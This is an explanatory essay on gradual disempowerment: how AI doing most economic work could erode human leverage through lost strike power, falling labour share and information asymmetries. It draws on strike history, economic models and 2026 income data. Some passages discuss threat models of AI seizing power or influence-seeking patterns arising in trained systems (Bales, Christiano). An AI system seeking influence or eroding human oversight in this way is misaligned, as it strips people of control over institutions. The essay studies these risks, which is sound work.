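# Keeping human decision power when AI does most economic work

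## What decision power is and why it has depended on human work

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over firms, governments and culture that happens as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without any seizure of power. Work has given people some of this influence because they can refuse to do jobs that others need. The threat of refusal has helped them win better wages and political rights. If AI systems come to do most paid work, that threat loses its force, even for people who keep their vote and their savings. Researchers disagree about how much influence people would then lose, and about whether ownership, law or technology could replace what work used to provide.

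The New England telephone strike of 1919 shows how much power workers could have by refusing to work. Every call needed an operator to connect it by hand at a switchboard, and by the First World War more than 8,000 women in New England did this job. They went on strike on 15 April 1919. The company hired strikebreakers, but they could not keep the system running, and business in the region came to a standstill. According to Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike*, a page from a Massachusetts public history project, within a week the operators had won a raise, a change to the split shifts they hated and a guarantee of their right to organise. They won despite opposition from the federal government, whose postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had held wartime control of the telephones and had refused for six months to negotiate or let the company do so.

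The company responded by trying to reduce the number of operators it needed. Dial telephones arrived within a few years but took decades to spread. Santa Catalina Island, off California, didn't get dial service until June 1978. In a working paper on the change, the economists Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and that even a narrow task can be hard to automate when it interacts with many others.

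Five years later, nearly 700,000 telephone workers across the United States walked out. Two days into the strike, The Christian Science Monitor's *US phone union hopes for new strike talks soon* reported delays for callers who wanted an operator or directory information. Most callers dialled for themselves and got through smoothly, so the strike disrupted phone service far less than the earlier one, though it was far larger.

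Workers still had some leverage. According to the American postal workers' union (APWU, 2025), the strikers in the 22-day stoppage included line workers, repairers and the people who built the equipment. After two weeks they had a tentative national agreement, which their union's president said offered more job security as technology changed (The Christian Science Monitor, *New pact nearly completes the connection between AT&T and unions*). In 1986, during another strike at AT&T, The Harvard Crimson reported that about a tenth of the company's 33 million daily calls still needed an operator. Workers' leverage therefore shrank towards the tasks that machines could not do, and it came to depend on how long the company could manage without those tasks. Tasks that a whole economy needs in order to keep growing are called bottleneck work, and one of the main disagreements about AI is how much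 of this work people will keep.

### Power, comfort and private choice

Decision power is the ability of people, alone or together, to change what firms, governments and AI systems do. The operators of 1919 had this power over one firm and, for a week, over one government department.

People easily confuse decision power with money. Someone who lives on a generous monthly payment from the state has an income, but if the payment arrives whatever she does, and a minister can stop it at any time, she has no leverage over the state. She may be comfortable and free to choose her own films, friends and religion, yet none of her choices changes what any large institution does. Money can buy decision power, and people without decision power may not stay comfortable for long. But a person can have one without the other, and most of the hard cases in this subject are of that kind.

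The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three losses that the word "disempowerment" can cover. Domination means that someone else holds illegitimate power over you, unlike a good basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humans lose influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power. Gradual disempowerment involves no such seizure, but the distinctions still apply. For example, people who live comfortably but have no influence over the shape of civilisation are disenfranchised, though not incapacitated.

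Decision power is a stricter test than Bales's definition of human influence in one respect. Under that definition, humanity keeps its influence even if a single dictator decides everything, because the dictator is human, yet almost nobody in that world has decision power. Power concentration, in which a few people gain control while most lose it, calls for different remedies than a loss of control by everyone, although people outside the few might struggle to tell the difference.

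### Formal and real authority

A legal right to decide does not guarantee decision power either. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, the board over the executives, and the executives over the divisions, whose projects they often approve with little scrutiny. In an extreme case, every act of the British Parliament needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

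Information is what separates the two. In Aghion and Tirole's model a principal (the boss, say) and an agent (the subordinate) look into several possible projects, some of them disastrous. The principal learns enough to judge them with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal can still overrule the agent, but she might land on one of the disasters, so she approves whatever an informed agent proposes. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

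*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g(E)*

where *g(E)* is what it costs her to become informed, and *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the share of *B* that she can expect from the agent's favourite project.

The principal loses control through the middle term. Suppose *E* and *e* are both 0.9, so the principal makes 90 percent of the decisions and the agent makes 9 percent. If she then takes on so much business that *E* falls to 0.05, and has a better informed agent with *e* at 0.95, the agent makes about 90 percent of the decisions and she makes 5 percent, even though her right to overrule the agent is unchanged.

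Whether she should mind depends on *α*. If *α* is close to 1, she gets nearly everything she would have chosen without the effort, and may well be better off than when she was in charge. If it is 0.3, she gives up most of what she wanted and is badly placed to notice. Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, but their argument about information does not depend on the agent being human. They say that overload and urgency are among the conditions that give subordinates real authority, and we should expect both around AI systems that work quickly and in great numbers.

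Aligned AI does what its principal (the person or body it serves) wants, so it would have an *α* near 1 for that principal. This doesn't guarantee anything for anyone else. A perfectly aligned switching system at the telephone company would have served the company, and the operators would still have lost their leverage.

### Explicit and implicit control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) is the fullest statement of the problem. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed that July at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that people influence large institutions in two ways. Explicit control is deliberate steering, such as voting, boycotting a company, buying according to one's values or going on strike. Implicit control is the influence people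 have because institutions need their work and cooperation, whether or not anybody is trying to steer. A government that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend rights. A firm that sells to households has to make what households will buy, and Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is around 70 percent of US output.

A strike belongs to both kinds. Walking out is a deliberate act, but it has force only because the employer depends on the work. The Boston strike also involved dependence on the police, who would normally have helped to break it but sympathised with the operators and refused. Kulveit and colleagues treat this sort of refusal as important. Police officers, soldiers and clerks can all decline an order, and a ruler who relies on them has to keep that in mind. A ruler with automated police would not have to worry about the police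 refusing.

Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, through acts like voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
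4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. A company can turn wealth into favourable laws, and the laws into more wealth.
6. If enough of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an existential catastrophe.

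The argument depends mostly on the claim that explicit control would weaken along with implicit control. Implicit control would weaken almost by definition, since refusing to work puts no pressure on an institution that does not need the work. The claim about explicit control needs more support, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections may continue while politicians turn to AI systems to learn what laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. The electorate would then be in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens. They compare it to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and relies little on taxing its citizens' work. The paper supports its reasoning with historical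 cases but reports no experiment, and some researchers doubt that the loss of control would affect everyone.

The argument holds even if every AI system follows its instructions faithfully, because the pressure comes from competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight moves more slowly than a rival that does not, and a state that keeps people in its ministries and army may fall behind one that automates them. Kulveit and colleagues expect leaders who resist this pressure to lose their positions to people who don't.

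Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence. The labour share, the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, falls towards zero. People live on investments or public payments, while a growing part of the economy serves AI operations that have little to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues see a cultural parallel in Indigenous peoples in North America, whose arts are in some ways livelier than ever but who remain marginal in the surrounding states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, though entertainment might still be cheap and excellent. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains that people depend on decline for lack of paying customers.

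### Earlier versions and the position in late 2026

Kulveit and colleagues quote several predecessors. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that machine learning would make societies better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe as things that are hard to measure lose out. He also warned that influence-seeking patterns might arise inside trained systems and lead to sudden breakdowns. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) imagined a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker, until none of them has a commercial reason to protect human well-being. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) proposed an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The 2025 version by Kulveit and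 colleagues assumes less than any of these, since it counts people's loss of influence as a disaster even without influence-seeking AI or a final crash.

By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, Shaun Raviv said that big technology companies seem to release a new AI assistant almost every day, and named Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. These products are agents, software that carries out tasks for its user, now including shopping and office work.

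Many kinds of work still stop when workers strike. On 5 November 2026 the French unions called a general strike, and about one in six teachers walked out along with rail, energy and health workers. Much of the school system closed, fewer trains ran and electricity production fell, as Allie Reed reports in OnLabor's *Right to Strike or Right to Quit?*. The effect of a French teachers' strike in 2026 is closer to that of the operators' strike in 1919 than to the one in 1983.

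### Five questions for any proposal

Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a workable plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but there are partial plans. One is a citizens' fund, a publicly held pool of assets whose returns or shares belong to all residents or citizens. Governments could also take control of some compute, the computing capacity of chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. A human-decision mandate would legally require that a person make, approve or be able to overturn certain decisions. AI representatives could negotiate, invest, advise or speak politically for one person or group. Some people prefer to enhance human abilities so that humans can keep up with AI. The same five questions apply to all of these proposals.

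A proposal might give people a monthly payment, a share with voting rights or a veto, and these carry very different kinds of power. Where a proposal grants a right to decide, the holder also needs the time and information to use it, which is why Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies.

The state usually enforces it, and the state is one of the institutions people fear losing control of. Kulveit and colleagues warn that government redistribution can move the problem instead of solving it, because a state that hands out income gains leverage over everyone who lives on that income.

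Competition may undermine rules that limit AI. The more a rule reduces profit or military strength, the stronger the temptation to get round it, and a country that follows the rule alone may end up weaker than one that never adopted it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Any protection that ultimately relies on a threat to stop working weakens as people are needed less as workers. Telephone operators won a guarantee of their right to organise, but that right protected them less each time an exchange switched to dialling.

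Laws and funds take years to set up, and someone must have the power to demand them. If people wait until AI does most of the work, they will be bargaining without the leverage that won earlier concessions.

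## What happens to wages and workers' share of income when machines can do every task

If machines could do every job, wages would not have to fall to zero and might even rise, but workers could still end up with a negligible share of what the economy produces. For example, if a country's income grows fourfold while its wages double, labour's share of income halves. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that automation can raise wages while lowering labour's share, as long as that share starts above a level that depends on how much capital there is per worker.

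Economic models can only show where pay would go under stated assumptions, so data are needed to establish how the labour share has actually changed. The models' results differ mainly because some assume that machines eventually learn the last few tasks and others assume they never do.

### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out the case in which they do. He assumes that developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for him means knowing how to turn compute into any kind of useful work, and that the supply of compute then grows without limit. For each kind of work,

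*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *X* is how much of the work gets done, *L* is the part that people do, *Q* is the compute that firms devote to it, and *α* is the compute needed to match one person. If no computer can do the work, *α* is infinite. AGI makes every *α* finite, though some may be so large that using a computer wouldn't be worthwhile. Restrepo applies this to physical work, which computers would do by controlling machinery, and to work that relies on social interaction, such as therapy.

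Growth depends on some kinds of work more than others. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when the amount of that work also grows forever or the value of an extra unit rises without limit. Restrepo suggests that energy production, logistics, science and policing may be bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays limited. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

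Firms eventually use AI in all bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task while compute kept growing, their limited number would hold everything else back, and an extra unit of the task would become more and more valuable. Eventually that unit would be worth more than the compute needed to produce it, and firms would use machines for the task. Supplementary work may never become that valuable, so people may keep doing some of it.

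Pay can rise when machines do only some of the work, as a toy economy shows. Suppose ten people produce only meals, and each meal takes one person to cook and another to deliver. Without machines, five people cook and five deliver, making five meals, or half a meal per person. If they then get 100 units of compute and an AI that can cook a meal for one unit but can't deliver it, all ten people deliver. Output rises to ten meals, and most of the compute sits idle. Because compute is plentiful and couriers are scarce, each courier can earn a whole meal.

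Then AI becomes able to deliver meals, using three units of compute for each. Making and delivering a meal by machine takes four units, so the compute alone could produce 25 meals. The ten people still add to output, because each courier frees three units of compute for other work. The economy produces as much as if it had 130 units of compute instead of 100, which is 130/4, or 32.5 meals. No firm will pay a courier more than three quarters of a meal, because that is what three units of compute can produce. The wage can't stay below that either, because couriers would then be cheaper than machines and firms would compete to hire them.

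Restrepo's general result has the same form. If all work is bottleneck work and machines do some of each kind, output is

*Y* = *A*·(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy and *A* is the output that one unit of compute yields. *H* is human work measured in compute, with each worker counted at the *α* of the most compute-hungry task she can do. The formula relies on constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling every input doubles output. Before AGI, people and machines needed each other, and more of one made the other more productive. Afterwards their contributions simply add up.

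A worker's wage is then *A* times her *α*. It stays positive because compute is scarce and has other uses. People in supplementary jobs that firms haven't automated earn less, because firms would automate the work if it cost more. Restrepo expects such jobs to offer stability without rising pay.

### The ceiling on the labour share

Workers together earn *A·H* out of a total of *A*·(*Q* + *H*), so the labour share is

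*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

The couriers' share of income is 30/130, or 23 percent. If the economy's compute doubles to 200 units, output rises to 57.5 meals and each courier still earns three quarters of a meal, but the couriers' combined share drops to 13 percent. In an economy with supplementary work, the formula gives an upper limit on workers' share, because people in that work earn less than their compute cost.

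Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the lower figure, *H* for ten billion people (10¹⁰) is 10²⁶ operations per second. The ceiling on workers' share of income is then 50 percent if the economy's compute is also 10²⁶ operations per second, and about 1 percent if it is 10²⁸.

Using a 2023 estimate, Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹. It would have to grow 100,000-fold to reach even the 50 percent mark. By his figures, capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. Reaching the mark would take 45 years at that pace, or about 17 years if capacity doubled every year.

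These dates are uncertain, partly because the brain is a poor measure of how much compute an AI needs to do a job. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies with far less computation than a brain uses. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a typical worker's hardest task to 10¹⁴, the ceiling would fall to 1 percent when total compute was only 10²⁶. With the upper brain estimate of 10¹⁸, the ceiling would still be 50 percent at 10²⁸.

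The ceiling on wages applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work, meaning the tasks that the rest of production depends on. Until then, no amount of compute forces down the pay of people who do the bottleneck tasks AI can't. In the toy economy, when machines could cook but not deliver, the couriers received the entire output and compute went unused.

In a general strike, output would fall from *A*·(*Q* + *H*) to *A·Q*, a loss of the same fraction, *H*/(*Q* + *H*). A walkout by the ten couriers would have stopped every meal when only people could deliver, but once machines deliver too, it cuts output from 32.5 meals to 25. The telephone operators of 1919 won because nobody could replace them. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". With compute at 10²⁸, a walkout by every worker on Earth would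 cut output by about 1 percent, although a sudden stoppage might do more damage until firms had moved compute to the work people had left.

How soon the ceiling falls depends on how fast compute grows, which Restrepo takes as given. In *Discussion*, a comment for the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that this assumption hides much of what matters. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If compute stays expensive, people may keep jobs that machines could technically do. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer-vision tasks in which employing people stays cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halve every year.

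Their figures also give a reason to expect faster change. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Such progress lets each chip do more work, and where it cuts the compute that a job needs, it also makes it less expensive to replace a worker with a machine.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that machines will be better than people at everything. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that a country can gain from trade even if its partner makes every good more efficiently, by specialising in the goods where its disadvantage is smallest. People could gain from trading with AI in the same way. Restrepo gives the familiar version of this argument in slides for a talk on his paper, with AI making the bread and people making the wine.

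Compute keeps growing, but the number of people doesn't. If AI made only bread and left wine to people, bread would pile up while the supply of wine stayed the same. Using some of the compute for wine is better, so AI makes wine as well. Ricardo's theory allows for a country large enough to produce both goods, in which case its costs set their relative price. In the toy economy, people have a comparative advantage in delivery, so all ten work as couriers. They can't carry all 32 meals, so machines deliver the rest, and the machines' cost sets the couriers' pay.

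Comparative advantage therefore helps to explain why people would still have work and earn something from it, but it doesn't protect their share of income. The economist Philip Trammell uses Italy as an example in his Forethought essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, but the rest of the world still earns far more in total than Italy does.

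### Whether workers come out ahead

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI. If some of them could earn more by fencing off a zone without AI and working as people did before, doing so would raise total output. But competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available people and compute, so total wages outside the zone must be at least as high as inside it. The couriers, for example, earn three quarters of a meal with AGI, up from half a meal without machines.

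Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, while today's workers already live with a good deal of it. They doubt that moving from partial to full automation would help workers, and they note that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's guarantee also covers only total wages, so particular groups can lose heavily.

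In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks, and find that wages rise and then fall. Each advance raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment helps workers because more capital makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. Labour stops being scarce once the fraction of tasks that machines can do exceeds capital's share of the combined supply of capital and labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that happens at 10/11, or 91 percent. In one of their examples with that ratio, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 percent.

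Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | They keep rising, while output grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
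| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with Restrepo's argument. Wages in the model fall back to the level they would have had with no automation at all, which is also Restrepo's floor. That floor would give little protection to someone with a mortgage based on a modern wage.

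Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. He expects AI to expand the supply of resources such as land and energy. Korinek and Suh are less hopeful. When they add a fixed resource such as minerals to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could come about in a similar way, with AI-run businesses outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

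If AI also does scientific research, however, technology keeps improving, and Restrepo's equations imply that wages grow with it. Wages still grow more slowly than output, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

Wages during the transition also depend on what is holding automation back. If the limit is a shortage of compute, Restrepo expects workers to move out of each task gradually and total wages to rise as they do. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can cut a group's pay overnight, while people whose skills machines still lack earn large premiums for a time. In *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, the journalist Nick Lichtenberg (2026) draws a parallel with the building trades, where workers on American data-centre projects earn roughly 32 percent more than those on other sites.

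A government could slow automation to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this policy, wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all the output it could have had. A country that did this alone would fall further and further behind one that didn't.

### The last few tasks

Workers do well in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario because there are always some tasks that machines have not yet learned. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model around such tasks, which they call weak links. They assume that doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which they set at 0.3, well below the value of 1 at which unlimited amounts of one task could make output unlimited.

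The consequences are striking. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction *s* of today's economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would add 2 percent to output if *σ* were 0.5, and less if it were 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, would add 18 percent. But if *σ* were 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

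In this model, workers' long-run share of income can be almost anything from zero to 100 percent, with capital receiving the rest. If machines eventually learn every task, workers' share falls to zero, as in Restrepo's model. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, workers' share rises to 100 percent, because machine output becomes so abundant that only the human tasks are scarce. In between, if the human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish, workers' share stays near 63 percent, about where it is now.

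Jones and Tonetti say they can't tell which of these futures lies ahead. When they assume that automation continues at the pace of past American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and the growth paths look the same for the next 75 years. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, incomes explode around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Neither scenario uses measurements of what current AI systems can do. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they built its history of automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks and estimate when machines took them over. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones likewise concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

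Besides preserving income, weak links would let the people who do them keep the kind of leverage the telephone operators had, because they could halt an economy by stopping work. It is unclear how many people would have this leverage. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Many people could learn to do such work. But when Korinek and Suh let workers' skills differ, they find that a shrinking elite could earn ever higher wages while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the work. A high labour share would then be a poor guide to how most workers were doing.

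### Paying extra for people

Some work may stay human because customers want a human to do it. The economist Alex Imas makes this case in *What will be scarce?* He expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and live art.

Imas argues from the history of farming that if AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on human company, attention and craft. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. People eat no less, but food became cheap and they spent their growing incomes on other things. He cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes, and the rest to changes in relative prices.

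He and a colleague also tested how AI affects the appeal of owning something exclusive by having people bid for art prints, some one of a kind and others with many copies. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent but that of AI-generated art by only 21 percent, apparently because people felt that a machine could always make another. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* gives older evidence of the same taste. A painting that had sold for $2 million as a Picasso turned out in 2008 to be a forgery, and its owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect replica.

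The preference for human work has limits. In a study of eyeglasses described by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, people wanted frames made by hand but lenses made by machine, because they expected machines to make better lenses. Much of the relational sector similarly combines human and machine work. A patient may want a nurse at the bedside but prefer a machine to work out the dose.

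Even a mild liking for human work could in principle keep the labour share high. Forethought's essay gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. As machine-made goods become abundant, each additional one adds almost no satisfaction, and their price falls faster than their quantity grows. The supply of human work stays fixed, so it keeps its value, and its share of spending approaches 100 percent.

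Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. Other things will stay scarce too, including natural resources and unspoilt beaches. Spending on some goods, such as armies, has no natural limit because what counts is having more than a rival. If one machine-made good of this kind comes to dominate the economy, labour's share goes to zero. People's time is also limited, and an evening at a concert is an evening away from machine-made entertainment. If that entertainment becomes good enough, people may turn down the concert even when it's free. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation currently total less than 0.6 percent of national output, though this figure excludes the teachers and nurses on whom Imas's case largely rests.

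Restrepo answers that enough compute might make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and he doubts that the patient would insist on a person. Thompson and colleagues reply that this can't work for sport, because human struggle is the whole point. Restrepo grants in his slides that the value of arts and sports comes from watching people, but he finds it hard to see such work as a bottleneck when it has to compete with AI-made entertainment. Even if everyone came to regard some form of art as infinitely valuable, he says, it would sustain growing wages only for "a select few".

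Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink and argues only that it won't shrink to zero. He may well be right, and many people would then still have jobs and income. But they would have much less leverage than the operators had, because a strike by musicians or waiters deprives customers of something they enjoy without stopping the power stations, the data centres or the police.

### Who gets paid and who decides

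All these models describe who gets paid. In Restrepo's, competitive markets pay people what their work adds to output. Korinek and Suh's main model has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so the household grows richer even when wages collapse. This is a reasonable simplification for studying output, but it leaves out the question of who owns the capital, and it means owners and workers cannot want different things.

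Workers' pay depends on who holds power. Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political influence, and that workers might then no longer be paid the value of what they add. The market sets the couriers' wage of three quarters of a meal, so that wage lasts only as long as someone keeps the market competitive and lets the couriers sell their work freely.

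The models include decisions but don't specify who makes them. Korinek and Suh consider a government that slows automation to raise wages, and a society that reserves jobs such as judge, priest and lawmaker for people even though machines could do them. Restrepo calculates how best to divide compute between science and production. The equations don't show who would appoint that government or what people could do if it chose otherwise. A worker in Restrepo's economy could earn more than her grandparents did but have no say in what the compute is used for.

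## What income and employment data show by late 2026

US workers now receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since 1947, when the main official series begins. Most of the decline came before today's AI. The clearest sign so far that AI is reducing employment is among young people in a limited set of jobs.

In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share at 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, a record low. Government statisticians then revised the national accounts, and in November the Bureau reported 53.0 percent for the third quarter, also a record low. The November figures for labour costs and prices imply that the revised second-quarter share was about 53.3 percent, so the share fell in the third quarter.

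Revisions of this size are common. The first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1 percent, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the figure at 53.7 percent in June, and the November data imply about 54.0. So a change of a few tenths from one quarter to the next means little. The long decline is far too large for revisions to explain. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart showing the share at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960.

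### Two measures of workers' share

In December, International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported, from Commerce Department data, that employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income is the total that people and companies earn from production, and in theory it equals gross domestic product (GDP). According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of gross domestic income.

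The two figures differ because they cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently.

| | Bureau of Labor Statistics labour share | Compensation as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| Coverage | Businesses other than farms, about 76% of GDP | The whole economy |
| Government and nonprofit staff | Left out | Included |
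| Rental value of owner-occupied homes | Left out | Included, as income that isn't pay |
| Self-employed people | Credited with the hourly pay of employees in their sector | Their earnings count as other income |
| First year | 1947 | 1929 |

Both measures count benefits as well as wages, but they treat self-employment differently. If an accountant on average pay leaves her firm and does the same work for the same money as a freelancer, the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure does not change, because the bureau assumes that she still earns what an employee would. In the other measure, her income no longer counts as employee compensation, so workers' share falls although nobody is worse off. However, the bureau's assumption credits a struggling freelancer with too much labour income and a highly paid consultant with too little.

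The 50 percent line therefore has no special meaning, and workers' share is above it on one measure and below it on the other. Still, one percentage point of GDP is a large amount, about $330 billion a year when GDP is about $33 trillion.

### Why the share has fallen

In a November speech on inequality and AI, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that labour's share of US national income stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001 and fell faster after the pandemic (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Part of the fall comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

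These dates rule out AI as the main cause. By 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the share was already mostly between 54 and 57 percent. The bureau's data imply an average of about 54.5 percent for 2024. Even if AI had caused the whole decline since 2024, it would account for about 1.5 points of a fall of at least seven points since 2001.

AI could still be behind the recent acceleration. The labour share depends on three things that the bureau publishes:

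labour share = (hourly pay ÷ price of output) ÷ output per hour

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5 percent, the price of what businesses produce rose 4.1 percent and output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Pay therefore rose only about 0.4 percent relative to those prices, less than productivity did, so the labour share fell by about 1.7 percent of its level, from roughly 53.9 percent to 53.0 percent. Hourly pay still rose 1 percent after consumer inflation.

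Most of that drop came in the second quarter, when output prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent and pay rose at only 4 percent. Productivity grew at 2.1 percent, close to its average since 1947, and hours worked rose slightly. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, attributes inflation that spring and summer to oil. The gap between price and pay growth explains that quarter's drop better than a sudden replacement of workers by machines would.

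Economists have several explanations for the longer decline. Barr listed three that research supports: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. GDN Online added globalisation.

If technology explains the fall in the labour share, that technology need not be AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and slower hiring by companies that had taken on too many people after the pandemic. Hiring Lab likewise sees the gains as a recovery from the productivity slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022. Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, exactly its average since 1947, and the labour share held steady for the first half-century after 1947.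 Growth in output per hour doesn't reduce the labour share if pay keeps up with it, so any explanation has to account for why pay stopped keeping up.

Market concentration is one possible reason. A company with few competitors can keep the savings from a new machine as profit, while a company with many would have to cut its prices. Roytburg reports that profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in American companies outside finance rose after the pandemic and stayed higher. Both findings are consistent with market concentration, but profits would also be high if workers had lost bargaining power.

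Phillips favours weaker bargaining power as the explanation. Employers briefly scrambled for staff during the pandemic, but workers' position has worsened markedly since, and unions had already been shrinking for decades. But bargaining power and technology are hard to separate. Telephone companies, for example, used dial switching to reduce their dependence on operators. A firm that can credibly threaten to automate a job may hold down pay without buying any machines. If AI is already having that effect, it would appear in the wage data as weak bargaining.

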